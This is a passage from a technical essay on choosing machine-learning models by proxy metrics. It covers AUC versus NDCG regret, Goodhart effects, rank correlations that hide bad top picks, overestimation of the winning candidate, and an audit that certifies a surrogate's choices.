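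The metric classes are a rough guide to whether a choice made on one metric is good on another. Pu and colleagues claim that optimal accuracy implies optimal precision@k because both metrics are pointwise. Their proof assumes that a classifier with optimal accuracy ranks every relevant item above every irrelevant one, which is only possible when the labels are certain. In the two-item example, the program ranks the weaker item first, so its expected precision@1 is 0.6 instead of the possible 0.9.

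AUC and NDCG have the same optimal set, but a ranking that is nearly optimal on AUC can be far from optimal on NDCG. If a program ranks the only relevant item second in a list of 1,000, one pair in 999 is in the wrong order and the AUC regret is 0.001. NDCG falls from 1 to $1/\log_2 3 = 0.63$, a regret of 0.37. At rank ten, the regrets are 0.009 for AUC and 0.71 for NDCG. If the NDCG regret is smaller than it is at rank two, the relevant item must be in first place, so the AUC regret is zero.

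Pu and colleagues bound each regret by a constant times the other. Write $v(i) = 1/\log_2(i+1)$ for the credit at rank $i$, with $n^+$ relevant and $n^-$ irrelevant items among $n$. The constants are

$$C_{\text{AUC}\to\text{NDCG}} = \frac{[v(1)-v(2)]\,n^+n^-}{\sum_{i=1}^{n^+} v(i)}, \qquad C_{\text{NDCG}\to\text{AUC}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n^+} v(i)}{n^+n^-\,[v(n-1)-v(n)]}.$$

For the list with one relevant item, the published constants are about 369 and 69. The first is exact, since ranking the item second produces that ratio. The second is far too high because the proof treats every lost place as if it were the step from rank 999 to rank 1,000, but an item can't reach the bottom without first passing the top places, where each step loses much more. The true worst ratio, reached when the item comes last, is about 1.1. So the asymmetry in this case is much stronger than it looks from the published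 constants.

The amplification from AUC to NDCG is weaker when many items are relevant. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are relevant, and one irrelevant item is ranked first, which moves all 500 relevant items down one place. The AUC regret is 0.002 and the NDCG regret is about 0.013, six times as much. No other arrangement of this list gives a higher ratio, although the constant in the bound allows a ratio of about 1,300. Pu and colleagues conclude that the amplification grows like $n \log n$ in balanced lists, which is correct only as an upper bound. AUC is a poor guide to NDCG mainly when relevant items are rare, as in web search and most recommendation.

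They also trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, with three different loss functions. The recommender with the highest AUC scored 0.9212, and another scored 0.9207. On NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten places, the same two scored 0.2349 and 0.2434, so choosing by AUC gives up 3.5 percent of the achievable NDCG@10. With only three candidates and an AUC difference of 0.0005, another round of training might reverse the choice.

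A developer who needs a good order can also use metrics that don't compare pairs. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) proves that a small regret on certain losses guarantees a small regret on AUC. These losses score the predicted probability itself, as squared error does, and their expected value is lowest when the prediction equals $\eta$. Unlike accuracy, they penalise the program that gives the two items 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.6.

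Transfer can also fail in both directions. Some software identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments, by choosing from a list of known molecules. One metric counts exact hits, and another gives partial credit for a similar molecule. Suppose one candidate has a 40 percent chance of being correct and resembles nothing else on the list. Two others each have a 30 percent chance, and their similarity to each other is 0.95. The first candidate is the best choice for exact hits, but its expected similarity is only 0.40, while either of the other two has an expected similarity of $0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.585$. Choosing by hits therefore lowers expected similarity by 0.185, and choosing by similarity lowers the chance of a hit by ten percentage points. *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) derives bounds on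 both losses. The bounds get worse when the list contains near-duplicates, which the paper found in some candidate lists of the MassSpecGym benchmark.

### The average loss when both metrics are normal

All these bounds are for the worst case. To estimate a typical loss, one has to assume something about how the candidates' values are distributed, and the simplest assumption is that A and B are jointly normal. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let $r$ be their correlation. Then

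$$B = rA + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of A. Choosing the highest A does nothing to $Z$, which still averages zero. A candidate that stands $a$ standard deviations up on A therefore stands $ra$ up on B, on average.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that distance, 2.51, above the mean. The best of the pool on B also averages 2.51, so the average regret on B is $2.51(1 - r)$. The last column below assumes that one standard deviation on B equals three accuracy points.

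| Correlation of A and B | Average standing on B of the best of 100 by A | Average regret on B | In accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 0.65 | 1.63 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

With a tolerance of two points, the average loss is acceptable at 0.95 and too large at 0.65. A single choice can be much better or worse than the average. At a given value of A, the standard deviation of B is 0.31 when $r$ is 0.95 and 0.76 when $r$ is 0.65. (These are ordinary Pearson correlations. For normal variables, Spearman's coefficient is slightly lower, at 0.945 and 0.63.)

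If the engineer chooses by a surrogate for A instead of by A itself, and the surrogate's errors are unrelated to B, then its correlation with B is its correlation with A times the correlation between A and B. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.9 with A has a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ with B in the first case and 0.585 in the second. The candidate it ranks highest out of 100 is then 2.14 or 1.47 standard deviations above the mean on B. This assumes the errors are unrelated to B, but a surrogate may rely on features that matter more for B than for A, in which case its correlation with B will be higher than the product.

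A larger pool raises both the quality of the choice and the regret. The best of 1,000 by A averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on A. With $r = 0.65$, the choice's average standing on B rises from 1.63 to 2.11 and its average regret from 0.88 to 1.13. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "benign" for this situation, in which the goal keeps rising without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter, although the correlation between the two among the selected candidates goes to zero. The correlation disappears because the top candidates become near-ties on A, like the first four in the pool of six, while their spread on B hardly shrinks.

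The normal model assumes that A and B are related in the same way at the top as in the middle. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a small example where this assumption fails. Let B be standard normal, and let A equal B plus an error. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when B is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every value of B and has no thick tails. The correlation between A and B is about 0.52, so the formula predicts that the best of 100 candidates by A will be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on B. But nearly all candidates with a very high A have a B between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. The paper gives zero as the limit of B as selection gets stricter. The limit is actually one, because among these candidates, those with B close to 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same A. Either way, B stops improving, whereas it would keep rising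 if the error were of the same kind but independent of B.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a worse case, in which the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal. Accuracies can't fall below zero, so an engineer won't see anything that extreme. But a few candidates that do very well on A and badly on B are enough to invalidate the formula, and they barely affect $r$, which depends mostly on the many candidates in the middle.

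### When the target is too noisy to choose by

So far, choosing directly on B has given zero regret on B, which requires exact measurements of B. When those measurements are noisy, choosing by another metric can give better results on B than choosing by B itself.

Suppose 100 networks have true accuracies on B with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of one point. The engineer measures each on 1,000 images, which adds a standard error of 0.95 points, so the measured values have a correlation of 0.73 with the true ones. By the normal formula, the network with the highest measured B has an expected true accuracy 1.8 points above the mean. Suppose also that A has a correlation of 0.95 with B, and that the noise in measuring A is 0.3 of A's standard deviation. Measured A then has a correlation of 0.91 with true B, and the network with the highest measured A has an expected true accuracy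 on B 2.3 points above the mean.

If A had a correlation of only 0.65 with B, choosing by A would give 1.6 points, which is worse than choosing by the noisy target. The break-even point is a correlation of about 0.76. More data also shifts the balance. With 10,000 images for each network, choosing by measured B gives 2.4 points and beats A even at a correlation of 0.95. More data reduces the noise in B but doesn't bring A any closer to B. (All these figures assume independent errors. Networks tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes, which makes comparisons between them less noisy than this.)

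Soon after the metric changes from A to B, an engineer may have many labels on A and only a few noisy ones on B. Switching to B immediately can then lead to worse choices than staying with A, even though B is the right objective.

Rosset's *Model Selection via the AUC* (2004) analyses an early case in machine learning where choosing by one metric gives good results on another. It compares choosing a classifier by its error rate on a test set with choosing by its AUC there, when the goal is a low error rate on future data. It shows that AUC can be the better criterion even for this goal, and explains this as a trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. AUC only approximates the goal, but a limited test set may estimate it more precisely than the error rate. In a test with 50 sick and 950 healthy patients, AUC is computed from 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient,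 whereas the error rate depends only on which side of the threshold each of the 1,000 patients falls. Many of the pairs share a patient, so the gain in precision is much smaller than those counts suggest.

AUC can have the same problem when it is the target. Wu, Flach and Ferri point out in *An Improved Model Selection Heuristic for AUC* that AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny difference between two scores counts as much as a large one, although a new sample can easily reverse the tiny one. They warn that picking the model with the highest AUC on the validation data may therefore overfit those data.

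Language-model developers now face this problem at a larger scale. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how well small models predict which training data will be best for a large one. It ranks 25 text collections by the benchmark scores of small models trained on them (60 to 750 million parameters), then compares that ranking with the one from models of about a billion parameters. Its measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of collections that both rankings put in the same order. This is Kendall's coefficient on another scale. If the rankings agree on nine pairs in ten, decision accuracy is 0.9 and Kendall's coefficient is 0.8.

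Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores over the last few checkpoints of a training run, again divided by their average. Noise can be considerable. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, for example, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. They recommend switching to a metric with a better ratio where one exists, for example from accuracy to perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct text. A more stable ranking by perplexity is useful only if it agrees with the ranking by accuracy, so that agreement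 still needs to be checked.

A cleaner metric can also correct a noisy one instead of replacing it. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) adjusted the final results of training runs using each run's validation loss a third of the way through. For a small vision transformer, this reduced the variance by 7 to 18 percent on all three datasets. For ResNet-18, an older image network, it increased the variance on all three, because estimating the adjustment added more noise than it removed. Using the data to choose which training log entry to adjust by was worse, and increased the variance in six of nine combinations of network and dataset.

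The same danger arises when an engineer tries several proxies on a few noisy results and keeps the one that looks best. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) offers a remedy for companies that have run many experiments. For each proxy, it estimates how much the target would have gained if the company had used that proxy to make its decisions, with separate parts of the data used to make the decisions and to estimate the gains. The company then adopts the proxy with the largest estimated gain, which may not be the one most correlated with the target.

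## Why a correlation over all candidates can misjudge the top

A surrogate can correlate almost perfectly with the objective over all candidates and still pick a bad one. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) proves this with a surrogate that makes a single mistake. The paper studies structured pruning, which shrinks a trained network by removing whole parts of it. Each candidate is a mask, a list of the parts to remove, and there are usually far too many masks to test them all.

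### Good agreement with a bad champion, and the reverse

Take 100 masks. The best leaves the network with an accuracy of 95 percent, the second best with 75 percent, and the other 98 with less. The surrogate scores every mask with its exact accuracy, except that it swaps the scores of the best two. It therefore picks the second best and loses 20 points. Two ranks are off by one place each, and one pair is in the wrong order, so

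$$\rho = 1 - \frac{12}{N(N^2-1)} = 0.99999, \qquad \tau = 1 - \frac{4}{N(N-1)} = 0.9996.$$

Neither formula includes the gap between the best two masks, so the regret can be any size. The root-mean-square error does depend on the gap. For a gap of $M$, it is $M\sqrt{2/N}$, or 2.8 points here, but it also goes to zero as more correctly scored masks are added to the pool.

Ma and Zhao give a similar example for R-squared. Half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate scores 999 of them exactly and gives one of the worthless candidates a score of 1.1. The squared errors add up to 1.21 and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 250, so R-squared is $1 - 1.21/250 = 0.995$. The overrated candidate has the highest score, so choosing by the surrogate yields 0 instead of 1, a loss equal to the full range of the objective.

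In both examples, the candidate with the second-highest score is one of the best on the objective, so an engineer who tested the top two scorers on the objective would lose nothing.

A surrogate can also do badly on a measure taken over all candidates and still pick the best one. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate scores them 0 and 5, it picks the better one, but R-squared is −31. That is only a problem of scale, but rank coefficients, which ignore scale, can also be low when the top choice is right. A surrogate that puts the best of 100 candidates first and ranks the other 99 in reverse order has a Kendall coefficient of −0.96 and no regret.

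Ma and Zhao also construct two surrogates with the same mean squared error and opposite results. Suppose one candidate is 10 points better than 99 equal ones. The first surrogate's score for every candidate is off by two points, up or down. The best candidate still ranks first, because these errors can reduce its lead by at most four points. The second surrogate scores every candidate correctly except one of the weaker ones, which it overrates by 20 points. Its mean squared error is also $400/100 = 4$, but the overrated candidate is chosen, and the regret is 10 points.

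### Few pairs involve the best candidates

Kendall's coefficient weights every pair of candidates equally, and the best of $N$ candidates appears in only a fraction $2/N$ of the pairs. In a pool of 100, that is 99 of 4,950 pairs, and only 45 pairs consist of two candidates from the top ten. A surrogate that reverses the order of the top ten and ranks everything else correctly still has a Kendall coefficient of 0.98 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.998, but the candidate it ranks first is actually the tenth best.

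*What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) found that Spearman's coefficient was a poor indicator of how well a method chooses a task to train a language model on before the target task. The coefficient penalises a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top.

### A maximum picks out overestimates

The champion may have the highest score because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates it. The more candidates the engineer screens, the larger the biggest overestimate among them. Ma and Zhao prove that if the errors average zero and their tails are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the champion's expected overestimate is at most

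$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)} \le 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

They also show that it can grow at this rate. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the champion is the candidate with the most favorable error.

| Pool size | Average overestimate of the champion, all candidates equal | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
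| 100,000 | 4.4σ | 4.8σ |

The growth is slow. Screening a thousand times as many candidates, 100,000 instead of 100, raises the average overestimate by only three quarters.

An overestimate can be larger than the regret, though. When all candidates are equally good, the champion does worse than predicted, but the engineer could not have chosen better. If the true values instead have a standard deviation of one point and the errors half a point, both normal and independent, the champion of 100 candidates is overestimated by 0.56 points on average, while its average regret is only 0.26 points.

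Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If a surrogate overestimates a fraction $p$ of all candidates by more than the tolerance, the chance that the champion of a pool of $N$ is one of them is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 1 percent and a pool of 100, this limit is 63 percent. The chance reaches the limit when the badly overestimated candidates have the highest scores.

Whether a pool's champion, the candidate with the highest predicted score, is overestimated depends on the particular surrogate. Ma and Zhao fitted ten ridge regressions to random samples of settings for the diabetes model. Each overestimated 28 to 33 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance. In pools of 1,000, four of the regressions overestimated nearly every champion by that much, five overestimated less than 1 percent of champions, and one overestimated 13 percent. Random forests and nearest-neighbour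 models had similar error rates on random candidates, up to 33 percent, but almost never overestimated the champions of large pools. One likely reason is that both predict averages of training labels, so they can't score a candidate above the best label, whereas a ridge regression can extend a trend far beyond its data.

A further test by Ma and Zhao supports this explanation for ridge regression. Of 60 ridge fits, 20 failed on most champions. How far the champion's score exceeded the highest training label separated these 20 from the others almost perfectly (AUC 0.996). The same measure did not help identify failures among 60 gradient-boosted tree fits, but only seven of those failed, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

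### Good candidates are harder to rank

Correlation also depends on how much the candidates' true values vary. If scores and true values are jointly normal with an overall correlation of 0.95, the correlation among the best 5 percent of candidates is only 0.75. An overall correlation of 0.65 falls to 0.30. The correlation drops because the true values of these candidates lie closer together, not because the errors are larger.

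Some researchers therefore report both figures. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of methods that score networks without training them, calculates Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients over all architectures and again over the most accurate 5 percent. *FEAR* (2021) uses the best 10 percent, the best 20 percent and so on. A correlation over only the best candidates can't reveal a bad candidate with a very high score, because it leaves that candidate out. *FEAR* also reports how many of the top-scoring architectures are truly among the best, which reveals such candidates.

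### Near-ties make mistakes at the top cheap

Swapping the two best masks mattered only because they were 20 points apart. When many candidates are nearly as good as the best, a surrogate can misorder them with very little loss. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which every model performs equally well, so no score can correlate with performance and every choice has zero regret. The same paper points out that if a few much better models are added, the correlation may still be almost zero, but missing those models now means a large regret.

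Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RiPPLE*, measured both effects on real benchmarks. Their surrogate trains a few hundred architectures for the first part of the usual schedule, extrapolates their learning curves, and uses the results to rank all the others. These are some of their figures:

| Benchmark | Spearman's coefficient | True top ten among the ten highest scorers | Regret in accuracy points |
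|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 0.969 | 3 | 0.08 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.968 | 2 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet-16-120 | 0.968 | 0 | 1.49 |
| NATS-Bench, layer widths, CIFAR-100 | 0.983 | 1 | 1.10 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101, object classification | 0.843 | 0 | 1.94 |

The first three coefficients are nearly equal, but the regret on ImageNet-16-120 is almost twenty times that on CIFAR-10. The highest coefficient in the table comes with a regret of more than one point. In every case, the surrogate found few or none of the ten best architectures, but its regret never exceeded two points, which would be within Ma and Zhao's tolerance for NAS-Bench-201.

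### Five measures on one small ranking

For these reasons, surrogates should be evaluated with measures that focus on the candidate they select. In an invented example, six networks have accuracies of 94, 93.5, 93, 90, 86 and 80 percent, and the tolerance is two points. Four surrogates rank the networks. The first ranks them all correctly, the second reverses the best three, the third puts the 90 percent network first and keeps the rest in order, and the fourth reverses the worst three. The last three surrogates each put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, so each has a Kendall's coefficient of 0.6.

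| Measure | Perfect | Reverses best three | Puts the 90 first | Reverses worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's coefficient | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Top-2 recall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-weighted Kendall | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regret with all six in the pool | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Pairwise inversion rate | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| $q_{\text{sel}}$, pools of two | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.231 | 0.185 |
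| Share of pools of three with regret above two points | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last row is useful to an engineer who screens three networks at a time. That row, the inversion rate and $q_{\text{sel}}$ all come from drawing the networks at random with replacement.

**Top-k recall** is the share of the true top $k$ that appears among the $k$ highest scorers. NAS papers usually call it precision@k, which is equal to recall when both lists have $k$ members. It ignores how bad the wrong entries are, so a harmless reordering of the best three candidates can score the same as a choice that loses four points. An engineer who tests a whole shortlist needs only one good candidate on it. For this case, *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) measures the best true rank among the top scorers, and *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*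 uses the same measure with shortlists of ten.

**Top-weighted rank correlation** gives more weight to mistakes near the top. The version in the table weights each pair by one divided by the true rank of its better member, so a pair that includes the best network has weight 1 and a pair whose better member ranks fifth has weight 0.2. It correctly penalizes the reversal at the bottom least. But it uses only ranks, and it gives the surrogate that loses one point a lower score than the one that loses four. *What to Pre-Train on?* raises the same objection to another rank-based measure and reports regret alongside NDCG.

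**Selection regret** measures the loss directly, but only for the pool being tested. The surrogate that reverses the worst three networks has no regret when all six are in the pool, but it fails to pick the best available network in 11 percent of the smaller pools, namely those that contain none of the best three. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) recommends rank correlation as a supplement because reordering the losing candidates leaves regret unchanged but usually changes the correlation.

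Regret measured in a single pool also depends partly on luck. Yang and colleagues had their surrogate choose from repeated samples of 3,000 architectures, and on CIFAR-100 its choice averaged 1.3 points below the best in the sample, compared with 0.56 in the table above. Measuring regret also requires a rule for ties. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) uses the average true value of the candidates tied for the top score, which is what choosing among them at random would give on average.

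**The pairwise inversion rate**, $q_{\text{inv}}$ from the previous section, counts only pairs that differ by more than the tolerance, so it correctly ignores reordering among near-ties. However, it counts an inverted pair at the bottom of the ranking the same as one at the top, and it can miss failures that require two rare candidates.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates is excellent, 1 in 1,000 is poor but gets the surrogate's highest score, and the surrogate ranks all the others correctly. Drawing pairs at random reveals the mistake about once in a million draws. But a pool of 1,000 candidates contains both kinds about 40 percent of the time, and the surrogate then picks the poor one.

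The champion-inversion rate, $q_{\text{sel}}$, is more sensitive to such mistakes because it compares a fresh candidate with a champion. In the same example, the champion of a pool of 1,000 is the poor candidate 63 percent of the time, so a fresh draw reveals the mistake about once in 1,600 rounds. In the table, $q_{\text{sel}}$ ranks the four surrogates in the same order as their failure rates in pools of three do.

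The main drawback of $q_{\text{sel}}$ is that it isn't zero even for a perfect surrogate. In the first column, the perfect surrogate has a $q_{\text{sel}}$ of 0.148, because a fresh network can be better than every network in a small pool. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate fails on a pool of $N$ with a probability of at most $N$ times its $q_{\text{sel}}$ for pools of $N-1$. For the perfect surrogate and pools of three, this gives a bound of 44 percent, although that surrogate never fails.

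With no ties and no tolerance, the limit is useless for a perfect surrogate. The fresh candidate is as likely as each of the $N-1$ others to be the best, so $q_{\text{sel}}$ is $1/N$ and the limit is 100 percent. As a remedy, Ma and Zhao mention counting only fresh candidates that score below the champion, which would change the values in the table to 0, 0, 0.153 and 0.060.

### How well the measures predict regret

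Ma and Zhao tested three of these figures on 432 fitted surrogates. The candidates were settings of the diabetes model, settings of the breast-cancer classifier, and cells from NAS-Bench-201. For each of these three sets, they trained six kinds of model, including random forests, ridge regression, nearest neighbours, and a version of gradient boosting designed to predict low. They trained each kind at three training sizes with four random seeds, once on random candidates and once on candidates from the worse half only. The second condition imitates a design project whose existing data contain no really good examples.

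They then had each surrogate choose from thousands of random pools of 100 and recorded the average regret. The table shows the strength of the Spearman correlation between each measure and that regret, over the 72 surrogates in each row.

| Candidates | Training data | $q_{\text{sel}}$ | $q_{\text{sel}}$ from 120 rounds | $q_{\text{inv}}$ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes model | random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
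| Diabetes model | worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Breast-cancer classifier | random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Breast-cancer classifier | worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

R-squared was a reasonable guide for the diabetes model and a poor one on NAS-Bench-201, where the 95 percent intervals ran from 0.13 to 0.59 and from 0.08 to 0.54. An engineer could not have known from the R-squared values alone which case applied. Near-ties probably explain the weaker results for the breast-cancer classifier. About 25 percent of its settings were within the tolerance of the best, compared with 8 percent for the diabetes model and 2.5 percent on NAS-Bench-201, so the regrets were small and hard to rank.

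The very high figures for $q_{\text{sel}}$ are partly to be expected, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, because measuring it takes nearly the same procedure that produces the regret. Both involve drawing pools, using the surrogate to pick a champion, and checking that champion against the truth. The column for 120 rounds is a fairer test because it uses a number of true evaluations that a real project might be able to run. There, $q_{\text{sel}}$ still beats the other two measures in every row. The floor that makes $q_{\text{sel}}$ positive even for a perfect surrogate doesn't put it at a disadvantage here, since the floor is the same for all surrogates on the same task.

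The comparison is stronger evidence against R-squared than against correlation in general, because R-squared also penalises differences in scale. Surrogates that are designed to predict low, or were trained only on poor candidates, are likely to score every candidate too low. Ma and Zhao did not test Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient as a predictor of regret. The closest measure they tested is $q_{\text{inv}}$, which depends on the order of pairs. It did better than R-squared by at least 0.04 on five of the six rows and by 0.02 on the other.

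### When a good average is enough

Ye and Zhang conclude from their swapped masks that average agreement can guarantee a good choice only with an additional condition, and they derive two such conditions. The first is a margin condition: if no error exceeds $e$ and the best candidate leads the second best by more than $2e$, the surrogate must pick the best.

The second condition is coverage, meaning that the candidates used to check the surrogate include those it will choose among. Let $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ be the mean squared error over the candidates used for checking. Give each candidate in the pool a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. Write $q_{\min}$ for the smallest weight, and $\kappa$ for the largest ratio between a candidate's weight in the pool and its weight in the check. Then

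$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{q_{\min}}}.$$

When all weights are equal and the check covers $V$ candidates, including the whole pool, this bound on regret simplifies to $2\sqrt{V}$ times the root-mean-square error. With 100 candidates, an error of 0.1 points guarantees a regret of at most two points. With 10,000 candidates and the same error, the limit is 20 points, because all of the squared error could belong to a single candidate. If the check leaves out part of the pool, the error does not limit the regret.

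Their experiments suggest that coverage matters in practice but that the guarantees are too conservative to be of much use. They pruned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the QQP task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In 73,728 comparisons, they varied how much weight a fixed set of masks received. Less weight led to larger errors and more regret on all 16 outcomes they had specified in advance. The surrogate picked the exact best mask in 18.1 percent of the comparisons, but the margin condition was never met. The regret bounds are theorems, so they held every time, but they were often many times larger than the actual regret.

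Other evidence also supports correlation as a rough guide. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) compared quick scores for untrained networks by Spearman's coefficient and then by the overlap among the top 5, 25 and 100. The overall pattern was similar, although the paper describes the second measure as potentially more useful for finding the best architectures. In the repeated samples of 3,000, Yang and colleagues' surrogate chose better architectures than such quick scores on all three datasets. Its coefficient is about 0.97, while those of the quick scores stay below about 0.9 on NAS-Bench-201. In the previous section's normal model, average regret also falls steadily as correlation rises. In all these cases, the surrogate's errors are not much worse near the top than elsewhere.

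Even a surrogate that is accurate near its own choices may not help with the final task. Ye and Zhang also tested OSSCAR, a pruning method that refits the remaining weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. In 68 of 75 comparisons on OPT-125M, a small language model, this reconstruction was more faithful near the masks OSSCAR picked than among masks in general. But when they compared OSSCAR's masks with fixed alternatives by how well the pruned model predicted new text, 24 of 25 results were inconclusive and one favoured the alternative. On average the two choices were practically tied, with a difference in loss of 0.0008 (interval −0.0003 to 0.0018).

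Testing the candidates directly avoids the surrogate's errors but takes a lot of data. For questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Ye and Zhang compared $K = 128$ masks on up to $n = 1{,}024$ passages, discarding clearly worse masks at $J = 4$ scheduled checks. With 95 percent confidence, the mask they kept is worse than the best of the 128 by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KJ/0.05)}{2n}} = 0.139,$$

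on a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the answers. Halving this margin would take four times as many passages. The guarantee also covers only the 128 masks. On new passages, the chosen mask was clearly better than an alternative from outside the selection in one of four settings, and the other three were inconclusive.

One experiment is a case of objective drift because the masks were built using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then judged on TextbookQA, which has questions about school textbooks. Each of 20 comparisons set a surrogate's mask against an alternative fixed in advance on SQuAD. Seven favoured the surrogate's mask, six favoured the alternative, and seven were inconclusive. The results also varied within the same kind of pruning. In the comparisons that removed attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, BERT and RoBERTa each had two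 results in favour of the surrogate's mask and three against.

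## How a certificate for a surrogate's choices is earned, lost and renewed

A surrogate's errors matter among the candidates it picks, so those are the most informative to test. Ma and Zhao build an audit on this idea. The audit ends in a certificate, which they call a license, that gives a floor, meaning a true value that most later champions will reach.

### The audit

The engineer first chooses two small numbers. One, $\rho$, sets how often later champions may miss the floor, and the other, $\delta$, is the accepted risk that an unlucky audit gives too high a floor. The audit then runs as follows:

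1. Draw a fresh pool of $N$ candidates from the source that will supply the real pools.
2. Let the surrogate score the pool and pick its champion.
3. Measure the champion's true value, and test nothing else in the pool.
4. Repeat until there are $T$ values, with $T \ge (2/\rho)\ln(1/\delta)$.
5. Sort the values and take the one in place $\lceil 2\rho T \rceil$ from the bottom as the floor.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a share $4\rho$ of later champions will fall below this floor.

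Ma and Zhao use pools of 100 and set both numbers to 0.05. Then $(2/0.05)\ln 20 = 119.8$, so the audit takes 120 true evaluations, and the floor is the 12th smallest value. If that value is an accuracy of 86 percent, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at most 20 percent of later champions will be less accurate. The surrogate scored 12,000 candidates, of which the engineer trained 120.

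To prove this, let $u$ be the 20th percentile of the champions' true values. If more than 20 percent of later champions fell below the floor, the floor would be above $u$, so at most 11 of the 120 audited champions could have values of $u$ or less. But each champion has at least a 20 percent chance of such a value, so the expected number is at least 24. By the Chernoff bound, the chance of getting fewer than half the expected number is at most $e^{-24/8} = 0.0498$.

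This argument assumes that the audited and later champions are independent draws from the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the surrogate, so even one that scored candidates at random would earn a certificate, though with a low floor.

The Chernoff bound of 5 percent is loose here, because the exact binomial probability of 11 or fewer is about 0.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the same floor therefore supports a limit of about 15 percent of later champions instead of 20. The engineer could also keep the 20 percent limit and use the 17th smallest value as the floor.

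The lowest of 14 champions is also a valid floor at the same 20 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, because the chance that all 14 come from the best 80 percent is $0.8^{14} = 0.044$. On average, about 7 percent of later champions fall below the lowest of 14, and about 10 percent fall below the 12th lowest of 120. Auditing 120 champions instead of 14 mainly makes the floor vary less from one audit to the next.

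A good surrogate can have a high floor. The best of 100 random candidates is below the 97th percentile of all candidates only about 5 percent of the time. If the surrogate never misorders two candidates that differ by more than the tolerance, the floor will probably be at least the 97th percentile minus the tolerance.

Noisy evaluations lower the floor but require no extra rounds. For noise with normal-like tails and standard deviation $\sigma$, Ma and Zhao subtract $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}$ from the floor, or $2.45\sigma$ here, and raise the allowed failure rate from 20 to 25 percent. If repeat trainings of the same network have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the floor drops by 0.7 points. Training each champion four times and averaging the results halves the deduction.

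The 200 training labels and 120 audit runs are worthwhile when a project needs several designs. On NAS-Bench-201, blind drawing takes an average of 100 training runs to find an architecture in the top 1 percent. Ma and Zhao found that the champion of a pool of 100 was that good 25.3 percent of the time, so finding one took about four runs on average. Including the labels and audit, a project that needs 25 such architectures uses about 17 runs for each, and one that needs 100 uses about seven. The surrogate takes fewer total runs than blind drawing once a project needs at least four architectures. However, blind drawing is a weak baseline, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a smarter search without a surrogate certificate could close part of the gap.

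### Why testing random candidates takes N times as many evaluations

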